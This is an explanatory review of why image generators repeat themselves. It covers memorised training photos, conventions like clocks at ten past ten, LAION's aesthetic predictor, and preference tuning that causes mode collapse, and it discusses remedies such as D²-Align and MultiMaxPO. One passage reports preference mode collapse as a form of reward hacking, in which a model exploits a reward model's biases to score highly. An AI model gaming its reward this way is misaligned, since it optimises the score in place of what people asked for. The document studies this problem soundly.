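Training data can cause near-identical outputs for a prompt in two ways. If the same photograph appears hundreds of times in the training set with the same caption, the model may memorise it and reproduce it from most seeds. If thousands of different photographs of a thing share a feature, the model may treat that feature as part of the thing. For example, advertisers usually set watches to ten past ten, and many systems draw watches that way whatever time the user requests. Researchers can trace a copied photograph to its original, at least if the training set is public, but a convention like the watch setting has no single original.

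### Copied pictures

The best-known evidence of copying dates from 2023 and comes from models that are now old. Carlini, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched Stable Diffusion 1.4 for memorised pictures:

1. They computed CLIP embeddings for the 160 million training pictures, looked for near-duplicates, and selected the 350,000 most duplicated examples.
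2. They used each example's caption as a prompt and generated 500 pictures from it, or 175 million in all.
3. They compared the 500 pictures with one another. If at least ten were near-identical, they marked the picture as probably memorised.
4. They checked the marked pictures against the training set.

The third step treats very low variety across seeds as the sign of copying. Plain grey backgrounds made the software rate many unrelated pictures as similar, so the team cut each picture into 16 tiles and judged each pair by its worst-matching tile.

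A strict test based on pixel distance found 94 copies, and inspection by eye added 13 (the paper gives the total as 109). Fewer than one in 3,000 captions produced a copy, even though these captions were the most likely to do so. Most of the originals had at least 100 near-copies in the training set. Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58% of the copies, and most of the rest were product shots, logos and posters.

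Repetition was a good sign of copying but not proof. A strict rule identified 50 copies with no false positives, but catching all the copies required a looser rule, under which almost half of the flagged pictures might not be copies. So a prompt can return nearly the same picture from many seeds without reproducing any training picture. A recognisable likeness isn't necessarily a copy either: the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama" produced a clear likeness of Obama that was very different from every photograph in the training set.

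Duplication is the main cause of copying in these results, but not the only one. Using the same method on Google's Imagen, the team found that it copied 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures. Imagen also reproduced 3 of 500 unusual pictures that appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such pictures. The team attributes this difference to Imagen being larger and training for longer on fewer pictures.

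### Why a memorised prompt ignores the seed

Early lock-in starts from a first guess that averages the pictures fitting the prompt. If a caption has only one training picture, that guess is the picture itself. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, turn this idea into a theorem. Let $x^*$ be the training picture, $\hat{x}$ the network's first prediction of the finished picture, and $\varepsilon$ its average training error for that picture and caption at the noisiest step. For any tolerance $r$,

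$$\Pr\big(\lVert \hat{x} - x^* \rVert \le r\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\bar\alpha_T}{\bar\alpha_T}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{r^2}$$

apart from a small correction for starting from pure noise. The probability is over the random noise, so if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, nearly every seed leads to the same first prediction. The error has to be very small, because $\bar\alpha_T$ is close to zero. If it were 0.005, for instance, the first fraction would be 199. Repeating a picture in training is an obvious way to get there, since every copy gives the network another chance to reduce its error on that pair.

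Guidance then amplifies the effect. Without the prompt, the network's first prediction is close to $\mu$, the average of the whole training set, so the guided prediction is roughly

$$\mu + w\,(x^* - \mu)$$

With a guidance strength of $w = 7.5$, the prediction lies 7.5 times as far from the average as the training picture does. This pulls the array strongly towards $x^*$. In later steps, even the prediction made without the prompt can move towards $x^*$, because the array already contains traces of it. If both predictions reach $x^*$, they no longer differ, so guidance has no effect and the output is a copy. The theorem assumes an ideal network, so it explains how copying can happen but doesn't predict which pictures a real model will copy. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) attributes copying more to the embeddings that the text encoder passes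 to the network.

The same theory explains a common detector, which measures the gap between the model's first-step predictions with and without the prompt. The gap is usually large for a memorised prompt. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested this detector on 500 ordinary prompts and 500 that earlier work had linked to copying. A threshold that flagged 5% of the ordinary prompts caught 57.8% of those linked to copying, and one that flagged no ordinary prompts caught 32.2%. The detector also found only about 55% of the prompts whose pictures closely matched a training picture, so the misses can't be explained by linked prompts that might no longer produce copies.

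A detector like this would give mostly false alarms on everyday prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were memorised, only about one flag in 87 would be correct at the 5% setting. A large gap also shows only that the prompt strongly determines the first prediction, which a strong convention could probably cause too. The detector is therefore better for choosing prompts to investigate than for explaining why a prompt's outputs repeat.

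### Clocks at ten past ten

Clocks are a convenient test of conventional depiction because the angles of their hands show whether a picture matches the request. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) prompted 52 models on 7 October 2026 for a row of three identical wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three showed ten past ten in 67% of the pictures. The request for identical clocks may explain why the three matched, but not why they showed that particular time.

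Cazzaniga then asked 20 current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three clocks were right in 34% of the pictures when the prompt gave the times in digits, and in 30% when it described the position of each hand in words. Attaching a simple drawing of the three dials raised this to 75% for the 18 models that accept one. The models differed enormously, as these six show:

| Model | Dials at 10:10, no time requested | All three times right, digits | All three times right, with drawing |
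|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Drawing ten past ten by default and being unable to draw other times are separate problems. Seedream 5 Pro nearly always drew ten past ten when the prompt didn't specify a time. It got all the times right when the prompt gave them in digits, but made mistakes in three of nine pictures when the prompt described the hands in words. Ideogram 4.5 rarely drew ten past ten by default, yet it never got all three requested times right from digits. A clock showing the wrong time is therefore weak evidence of a convention unless the hands keep appearing in the same position.

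MAI Image 2.5 set every dial to ten past ten until it received the drawing, and then made no mistakes. The model can evidently produce other times, but the words in the prompt weren't enough to make it do so. In an earlier pilot, six pictures had the requested time printed on the dial or in a date window while the hands stayed at ten past ten.

Nine pictures per cell is a small sample, but a repeat on a second platform, with 18 pictures per cell, gave similar overall results for the 12 models available on both. AI models read the dials, and the two main readers agreed on 96% of them. A separate test in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) supports the main finding. The requested times varied, but ten past ten was still the most common result for four models, at 48.0% of the readable clocks from Flux.2, 47.0% from Gemini Nano Banana,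 33.7% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 26.2% from Flux.1.

None of this requires a copied photograph. The case, background and lighting can all change while the hands stay where they are.

### Wine glasses and full shelves

The part-filled wine glass is almost as famous as the clock, but it has been discussed more than tested. Liverpool Hope's *In vino veritas est intelligentiae artificialis?*, an expert comment on the university's website, describes systems that draw a half-filled glass whenever someone asks for a full one. It attributes this to training pictures in which most glasses are half full. This is plausible, because people rarely photograph wine filled to the brim and captions seldom mention the level. But the comment reports no test and no count of the glasses in any training set. Cazzaniga mentions the wine glass as a known example without testing it. The evidence on how current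 systems handle wine glasses is therefore much weaker than the evidence on clocks.

In *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems*, Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram (2025) tested 200 prompts for ordinary objects that should be empty, such as an empty table. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew the right state for 38% of them, SDXL for 33% and FLUX.1-dev for 19%. They point out that most photographs of kitchen shelves show full shelves, and that captions describe what is in a picture rather than what is missing. The shelves come out too full, whereas the wine glass comes out too empty, but in both cases the model draws the usual state.

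A convention can also include the subject's surroundings. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) reports that pictures generated for "a duck" almost always include water, and those for "a polar bear" almost always include snow. A request for a woman writing with a dart produces a woman writing with a pen.

Current systems still have trouble with unusual requests in general. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,092 scenarios in which a familiar rule of nature or society no longer holds. When the prompts spelled out what the picture should show, every model tested, including Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, still scored lower than on matching ordinary prompts. Some of that drop may reflect harder prompts. But scores improved when descriptions replaced familiar nouns, as one would expect if the models associate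 the noun itself with a standard picture.

### Why conventions survive the removal of duplicates

Deduplication software deletes extra copies of a photograph, but it isn't designed to delete different photographs that share a feature. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 different photographs of watches, 900 of which show ten past ten, plus 500 extra copies of one of those 900. Deleting the copies removes the main reason a model would memorise that photograph. But the share of photographs showing ten past ten falls only from 93% to 90%, so the convention is almost as strong as before.

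To weaken the convention, a developer would have to add photographs of watches showing other times, or give such photographs more weight in training. Captions that state the time might also help, because the model could learn to connect the usual position of the hands with the words "ten past ten" instead of with watches in general. Filtering the data for attractive pictures could strengthen the convention if the filter favoured advertising photographs.

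Some repeated features fall between a copied photograph and a conventional depiction. *MMDT* (2025), a broad set of safety tests, found that six open models tend to reproduce the "Getty Images" watermark. The watermark is a copy, but it appeared on many different photographs, so removing duplicate photographs would leave most examples of it in the training set.

### When users write the same prompt

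Pictures can also look alike because their prompts are similar. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) examines Civiverse, a collection of prompts and pictures from CivitAI, where people share modified versions of Stable Diffusion. The data covers October 2023 to April 2024. Even with exact repeats removed, about 67% of 2.5 million prompts were near-duplicates, sharing at least 16 of 20 words with another prompt. The most common pattern combined terms such as "masterpiece", "best quality" and "8k" with a description of a blonde woman.

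Groups of prompts that shared more words tended to produce more similar pictures, with a correlation of 0.33. That would account for only about 11% of the variation in similarity. The paper gives 18%, apparently because it swapped two numbers.

The Vendi score of the pictures also fell after February 2024, as the prompts were becoming more uniform. However, a new model, Pony Diffusion XL, had come out in January. It works best with a fixed series of tags, which appeared in about 40% of the February prompts. The switch to this model could have made both the prompts and the pictures more alike, so the timing doesn't show that one caused the other.

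Still, repeated prompts must limit the variety of a collection, whatever the model. The information that pictures and prompts share, one of the two parts of total variety, can't exceed the variety of the prompts themselves:

$$I(X; C) \le H(C)$$

If thousands of people describe the same blonde woman, their pictures will look repetitive together even if the model varies everything the prompts leave unspecified. Users are partly responsible for that repetition, but not for a model producing the same picture from every seed when given a single open-ended prompt.

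Repetition in the Civiverse pictures comes from both the users and the models. Users asked for the blonde hair, but the models also gave many of the women blue eyes, light skin and young faces that the prompts didn't mention. The developers are responsible for some of the repeated wording in the prompts, since Pony Diffusion XL produces better results when people use its tags.

### Studies that changed the training data

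Matching outputs to a training set can be strong evidence of copying, because two complicated pictures are very unlikely to agree in every detail by chance. It is much weaker evidence of where a convention comes from. Watches show ten past ten in both advertisements and generated pictures, but later tuning or a prompt rewriter could also contribute to this pattern. Cazzaniga calls a training-data origin a plausible hypothesis that the clock study did not test. Establishing the cause requires changing the data and retraining the model.

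Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of duplicates using CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small pictures. They removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained a new model. The number of training pictures they could recover fell from 1,280 to 986, a drop of 23%. So duplicates contribute to copying, but most of the copying remained after they were removed. The models had no text input, so the experiment can't measure how often a single prompt would produce near-identical pictures.

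In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained the main network of a text-to-image model from scratch on 200,000 pictures, deliberately repeating some of them. They gave each picture a border in a random shade of grey, and later had the model fill in the border around the same picture. A correct shade would show that the model remembered that particular picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, random guesses would come within 0.1 of the right shade about 19% of the time.

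| Copies in the training set | Pictures tested | Shade within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 176 (17.6%) |
| 100 | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| 2,000 | 10 | 4 (40%) |

Ten copies made no visible difference. The result for 100 copies is above chance, and the last two rows contain too few pictures to be reliable. These results are consistent with the earlier findings, because a model could reproduce a picture well but get the shade of its border wrong. The team recommends adding a pixel-distance measure when a dataset contains many exact duplicates.

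Changing the captions can also help. In *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026) reduced overfitting by varying each picture's caption at random during training. This fits the idea that the model memorises a fixed pairing of words and picture.

The best experiment on convention is in Jeong and Lee (2025), *Dominant vs. Dominated*. It starts from an odd result: the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" produces the castle from seed after seed, but rarely a coaster. Photographs of the castle look much alike, while coasters come in many shapes and materials. To test whether this matters, Jeong and Lee taught Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 new concepts such as "sks castle", where "sks" has no useful meaning of its own. For each concept they built five sets of 120 photographs, ranging from very uniform to fairly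 varied. They then combined the new concept with something else in 100 prompts, made ten pictures for each, and used a second model to check what was visible:

$$\text{score} = \frac{C_1\,(5 - C_2)}{25} \times 100$$

$C_1$ is the number of questions, out of five, whose answers confirm the new concept, and $C_2$ is the same count for the object paired with it. A picture that passes all five questions about the castle but only one about the other object scores 80. Scores tended to rise as the training photographs became more uniform, so uniformity made the new concept more likely to displace the other object.

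This is good evidence that, with the number of pictures held constant, a shared look in the training pictures can make a concept rigid. The score records only whether each thing appears, so it doesn't directly test variety across seeds. The most uniform sets required a CLIP similarity of 0.95, so they may also have included near-copies of the same photograph. Near-copies are less of a concern in the more varied sets, where the trend continued.

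Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram further trained five models on 7,600 generated pictures of empty objects, which raised accuracy on their 200 prompts by an average of 24.6 percentage points. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated the pictures, and a language model removed those in which the object wasn't empty. Stable Diffusion 1.5's own accuracy rose from 38% to 54%. It could already draw empty objects, and training on more of them made it do so more often. The same language model selected the training pictures and graded the results, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

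Both experiments added a small amount of training to a finished model. A more direct test would train two otherwise identical models from scratch, one on ordinary watch photographs and the other on photographs that show every time equally often, and then compare the clocks they generate.

### What closed training sets hide

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most hosted systems, so they can't count the copies of a photograph, read the captions, find out how many pictured watches showed ten past ten, or check whether the developer really removed duplicates. Even Carlini and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, could not publish examples of the 23 pictures they recovered from Imagen because its training set was private.

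A match between a generated image and a photograph on the web can suggest copying, particularly if the two share small, arbitrary details. Finding no match is weak evidence against copying, because the original may be in a private collection or no longer online. If a closed system keeps returning one picture that nobody can trace, the picture could be a copy, a conventional depiction or a result of later tuning.

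Research on memorisation still relies on old models, partly because researchers can identify duplicates in their training data. *Broken Memories* (2026) tests memorisation detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, using 500 prompts tied to known duplicates in LAION, the public collection of captioned web pictures used to train those models. Without a comparable list of known copies, it is hard to establish how well the same detectors work on the leading systems of 2026.

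Unlike some other systems, the DALL-E models that *MMDT* tested did not reproduce the Getty watermark. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have cleaned the training data or trained the models further, but only OpenAI could confirm either explanation.

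## Aesthetic filtering and preference tuning

Most developers steer their models towards pictures that people like, which they can do at two stages. Before training, they can score candidate pictures with an aesthetic predictor and discard those with low scores. After the initial training, they can use preference tuning, which trains the model further to produce pictures that score well with a reward model. Both stages favour some kinds of picture over others, so both could reduce variety even if the training data contained no duplicates.

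### Whose taste LAION's predictor learned

The best-documented predictor comes from LAION, the non-profit that assembled the web pictures behind early versions of Stable Diffusion. Its founder, Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes training the predictor to estimate how much people would like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. CLIP first turns the picture into an embedding $e$, and the predictor then computes a weighted sum of the numbers in it:

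$$\text{score} = w \cdot e + b$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The predictor therefore ranks pictures of every subject along a single direction in CLIP's embedding space. Schuhmann also tried more complex networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. He chose the simple version because he thought its top-ranked pictures looked best.

Stable Diffusion's developers trained the first version on the roughly 600 million pictures that scored 5 or higher, about a quarter of LAION's 2.37 billion pictures with English captions. Only 625,000 of the 2.37 billion, or about 0.03%, scored 6.5 or higher.

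Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings to three groups of people.

| Source of ratings | Pictures | Raters | Average ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photo contest site | 210.1 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
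| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web pictures | 18 volunteers | 1.5 |

Few people rated pictures outside the photo contests, and the 50 most active AI enthusiasts supplied 87.4% of that group's ratings. Contest members judged each photograph against a theme, such as skyscapes, but the predictor uses their votes as general ratings. It was also trained only on the average rating. An average of 5 can mean that everyone found a picture ordinary, or that half the raters loved it and half hated it. According to the original AVA research, the photographs that divided voters most tended to be unconventional.

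### What the predictor scores highly

Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 81,444 artworks from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. Cityscapes had the highest median score of the genres they list, at 5.97, followed by portraits at 5.90 and landscapes at 5.87. Abstract paintings had a median of 4.94. About 12% of the cityscapes scored 6.5 or higher, compared with 5% of the portraits, 4% of the landscapes and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings.

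Cityscapes may lead mostly because of two painters of city streets, Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard. Of their 384 works in the collection, 376 scored at least 6.5. If WikiArt classes nearly all of these as cityscapes, they make up about 70% of the cityscapes that scored that high. Without the two painters, the share of cityscapes scoring at least 6.5 would fall to about 4%, the same as for landscapes. The broader finding that realistic scenes score high has much better support, since realist, romantic and impressionist works all scored far above cubist and abstract ones.

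A similar pattern appeared in 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, and these were mostly paintings, prints and photographs by Western or Japanese artists. In LAION's own data, captions mentioning women were more common among images scoring above 6.5 than chance would predict, and captions mentioning men were less common.

Other developers agree that the predictor is biased, but they don't all describe the same bias. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes a team that found it strongly biased towards women, blurred backgrounds and soft textures. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) instead criticises it for scoring anime and casual snapshots highly. The report attributes these scores to training data from communities that share AI-generated pictures, although about 60% of the rated pictures were contest photographs. Its comparison also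 uses a handful of chosen examples and promotes a competing predictor, so Taylor and colleagues' much larger samples are better evidence.

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) shows how easily such tests can mislead. LAION's predictor gave SDXL-generated faces higher scores when software darkened the skin. For 210 photographs of real people, however, it gave the unaltered photograph close to its highest score and gave lower scores to both lighter and darker versions. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the score by a similar amount, so the predictor was apparently responding to the alteration more than to the skin tone.

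Filtering must change the mix of training pictures, but the size of the change depends on the cutoff score. A cutoff of 6.5 would remove every abstract painting in the WikiArt test, while a cutoff of 5, used for the first Stable Diffusion, would keep nearly half. None of these audits compared a model trained on filtered pictures with one trained on unfiltered pictures, so they show which pictures the filter favours but not how much it reduces variety.

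### From a filter to a reward

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also used LAION's predictor at the second stage, training a diffusion model to produce pictures with high aesthetic scores. Newer reward models, such as HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, are trained on people's choices between pictures and also take the prompt into account.

These models can still reflect a narrow idea of a good picture. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to the data behind HPSv3, a later version of HPSv2. About 89% of the people who rated its pictures were aged 18 to 40, and its developers trained only on pairs where rater agreement exceeded 95% confidence. This filter makes the ratings more consistent but removes the pairs on which tastes differ.

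To test the effect, Guo and colleagues took 300 ordinary captions and used a language model to add requests for qualities that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image models made one picture from each original caption and one from each altered caption, and reward models were used to pick the picture that better fitted the altered caption. HPSv3 picked correctly only 38% of the time, compared with 91% for an ordinary CLIP model with no preference training. CLIP's score shows that the requests were not too complicated to recognise. HPSv3 scored conventional attractiveness so highly that it often outweighed how well the picture fitted the caption.

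Models tuned on such rewards can have the same problem. A version of FLUX.1-dev tuned with DanceGRPO, using HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards, followed the altered caption no better than the original one in about 64% of cases. Its scores for how well faces matched a requested emotion were 0.27 for anger and 0.61 for happiness, compared with 0.51 and 0.50 for untuned FLUX.1-dev. But tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore caused no significant drop in how often it followed the altered captions.

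### How a mild preference becomes near-uniform output

Tuning usually balances two goals: earning a high reward $r(x,c)$ and staying close to the original model $p_0$. For a prompt $c$, the developer looks for the distribution of pictures $p$ that maximises

$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\, r(x,c) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured with the same kind of divergence as in distillation. A large $\beta$ holds the tuned model close to the original, and a small one lets it move further. To find the best $p$, define

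$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_0(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log (p^*/p_0) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the tuned optimum. It multiplies each picture's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

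Suppose a prompt has ten equally likely compositions, and one of them scores 1 point higher than the other nine. After tuning, the higher-scoring composition's share of the output is $e^{1/\beta}/(e^{1/\beta}+9)$. The table also gives the effective number of compositions, which is the Vendi score the output would have if the ten were completely unrelated.

| $\beta$ | Share of the favoured composition | Effective number of compositions | Chance that four pictures share a composition |
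|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 10% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 23% | 9.3 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 6.7 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.4 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 1.0 | 99.8% |

Tuning can make a model favour one composition much more strongly than the people whose preferences trained the reward model. Many reward models use a scale on which a picture with a 1-point advantage wins about 73% of comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, the favoured composition appears 2.7 times as often as each alternative, which matches the 73-to-27 split in people's choices. With $\beta = 0.2$, it appears 148 times as often, and the other nine compositions together make up only 6% of the output.

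Tuning can also make a rare composition common. At $\beta = 0.2$, one that made up 1% of the original output would rise to 60% if it scored 1 point higher than everything else. If it scored the same as the others, its share wouldn't change. Tuning should therefore reduce variation in the features that affect the score and leave variation in the rest roughly unchanged.

Only the ratio of the score gap to $\beta$ matters, so values of $\beta$ from papers with different reward scales aren't comparable. Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum. Some methods have no penalty, so $\beta$ is effectively zero and longer training shifts the output further towards the highest-scoring pictures. Guidance separately narrows the output during sampling.

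### Measuring preference mode collapse

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this loss of variety "preference mode collapse". They describe it as a kind of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's biases. For example, a model might make every picture glossy and overexposed because its reward model scores such pictures highly.

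Their test, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, with 800 for each of four features:

- *Faces.* The prompts describe people of different ages, ethnicities and appearances. The score is the average similarity of the generated faces according to face-recognition software, so lower is better.
- *Style.* The prompts name 27 art styles. The score estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the generated pictures cover, using a version of the retrieval score by Dombrowski and colleagues.
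- *Layout.* The prompts request a number of objects, such as three boats on a white background. Software locates the objects in several pictures from the same prompt and measures how little their positions overlap.
- *Tone.* The prompts ask for different levels of brightness, contrast and saturation. The score adds up how widely each of these varies.

Only the layout score compares pictures from the same prompt. The other three measure whether different prompts produce different pictures. So if a model draws the same face for a young man and an elderly woman, the problem is closer to default images than to prompt-specific collapse.

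Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with three existing methods and their own, D²-Align, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. GenEval measures how accurately pictures show the requested objects.

| Model | Reward | GenEval | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
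| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with the D²-Align correction | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety, including about three quarters of its style coverage and almost a third of its layout score. DanceGRPO came second on both. SRPO improved every variety score except tone, but its reward ended slightly below the original model's, so this result is weak evidence that a model can gain reward without losing variety.

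The choice of reward mattered as much as the method. Adding a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, to the reward raised Flow-GRPO's style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133. Its face similarity was then 0.276, about the same as the original model's. This is probably because a reward that depends on the prompt favours different pictures for different prompts.

### What the correction recovers

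D²-Align changes the reward instead of adding a stronger penalty. HPSv2.1 scores a picture by comparing its embedding with the prompt's. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy picture, so they looked for a more general adjustment of the same kind:

1. They freeze the image model and learn a vector $b$, which they add to and subtract from the prompt's embedding to get two shifted versions, $e_+$ and $e_-$.
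2. They combine these into a corrected embedding, $e_- + 1.5\,(e_+ - e_-)$, and adjust $b$ until the image model's existing pictures score as highly as possible against it.
3. They freeze $b$ and tune the image model, using the corrected embedding to compute the reward.

The second step may explain much of the effect. It raises the scores of pictures that the original model already makes, so training with the corrected reward probably shifts the model away from them less.

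In the main comparison, D²-Align scored higher than the original model on all four variety measures and also raised the reward. However, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained for 300 steps, while SRPO and the second stage of D²-Align trained for 20. Steps aren't equivalent across methods, but the more varied models may simply have had less time to collapse.

The last row of the table is a fairer test because DanceGRPO kept its original settings and only the reward changed. All four variety scores recovered to at least the original model's level. The GenEval score regained most of what it had lost under DanceGRPO but stayed slightly below the original. However, the correction also removed most of the gain in the ordinary HPSv2.1 score, which rose from 0.310 to only 0.319, compared with 0.361 without the correction. That is a real loss only to the extent that DanceGRPO's higher score reflected better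 pictures.

Human evaluations suggest that D²-Align's gains were real. Twenty evaluators compared pictures from the original model and the four tuned ones, and chose D²-Align's as the best overall 48.2% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In a separate test of variety, they chose D²-Align's pictures as the most varied in style 37.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the original model and 8.6% for Flow-GRPO.

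### Similar rewards, different losses

Part of the lost variety comes from how a method optimises the reward. Among all distributions with the same average reward, $p^*$ is the closest to the original model. A method that reaches the same average reward as $p^*$ but loses much more variety is therefore probably optimising badly.

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies reward over-optimisation, in which pictures keep scoring higher while they become less varied or stop matching their prompts. Its method, SQDF, gives feedback during denoising as well as at the end. After each step it predicts the finished picture, scores the prediction, and adjusts the model to raise that score. The predicted score stands in for a "soft Q-function", the reward the model can expect from that point on, allowing for the penalty.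 The setting $\alpha$ does the same job as $\beta$.

One experiment compared SQDF with SEIKO for tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards LAION's aesthetic score with a limited number of ratings. SEIKO is an earlier method that also penalises distance from the original model.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Prompt match (ImageReward) | DreamSim distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
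| SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

The aesthetic scores were almost the same, but SQDF's pictures differed from one another more than twice as much and matched their prompts much better. These results are averages over three training runs on an old model, so the size of the differences may not carry over to current systems. Still, they show that a high aesthetic score doesn't require such a large loss of variety.

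SQDF also gives less weight to the earliest denoising steps. Without this reduction, the aesthetic score eventually rose further, but variety and prompt match fell sharply. Kang and colleagues reason that early steps have little influence on the finished picture, which conflicts with Kwon and colleagues' results on early lock-in. Those results suggest that tuning the early steps less may instead work by protecting the stage where seeds produce different layouts.

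### Why the loss persists

Gwern Branwen argues in *Generative AI mode collapse* that developers keep releasing models that repeat themselves because they have little reason to notice the loss of variety. People immediately see that tuning makes the default output look better, but they notice the lost variety only across many outputs. Someone who tries DALL-E 3 after DALL-E 2, for example, sees a more polished picture on the first attempt. Branwen adds that the other side effects are hard to trace back to tuning, and that companies seem to regard the loss of variety as desirable or as a minor nuisance.

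This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it covers language models as well as image models. But the way an ordinary reward is calculated supports it. The average reward of a set depends only on each picture's score, so ten copies of a picture that scores 9 beat ten different pictures that each score 8.9. A side-by-side test with one picture per model can't detect repetition either. A model that has lost most of its variety could therefore get high scores from reward models and still satisfy evaluators and casual users.

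Comparing a single picture with its prompt does reveal some of the harm, however. In the DivGenBench experiment, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO lowered the GenEval score from 0.663 to about 0.52, so their pictures more often had the wrong objects, colours or counts.

Tuning also has benefits worth keeping. D²-Align raised the CLIP score for prompt match from 0.315 to 0.323, and to 0.328 when the reward included CLIP. Its PickScore and ImageReward scores also rose, although it had not trained on either. Someone who needs one good picture may care more about these gains than about variety across many pictures.

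Branwen's claim that researchers have largely ignored the problem is out of date, since several teams have published measurements and remedies. The comparisons may still understate how much variety tuning removes, because they mostly start from FLUX.1-dev, which Guo and colleagues think its developers had probably already tuned for aesthetics. A method that keeps all of that model's variety would not restore any variety lost in the earlier tuning.

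### Rewarding a set of pictures

A more direct remedy is to score pictures as a group. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, start with a list of $D$ kinds of picture that a prompt should produce, such as different colours. A scoring rule $r_d$ measures how well each picture represents kind $d$. For a set of $k$ pictures, the method takes the best score for each kind and adds them up:

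$$G = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \max_{i \le k}\, r_d(x_i, c)$$

Four red pictures earn credit for red only once, so replacing one of them with a blue picture raises the total. If every picture belongs to exactly one kind, and kind $d$ appears with probability $q_d$, the expected total is

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D} \left[1 - (1 - q_d)^k\right]$$

With two kinds and sets of two pictures, a 90–10 split gives 0.99 + 0.19 = 1.18, while an even split gives 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. An even split always scores highest if $k$ is at least 2 and nothing else affects the score. If $k = 1$, every split gives the same total, so the reward doesn't encourage variety. The method, MultiMaxPO, combines this reward with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

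The team first tried it with seven colour categories on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They took the best score for each colour in a set of 12 pictures, and the average of these scores rose from 0.236 to 0.370. With the same colour scores but $k = 1$, this average instead fell slightly to 0.227.

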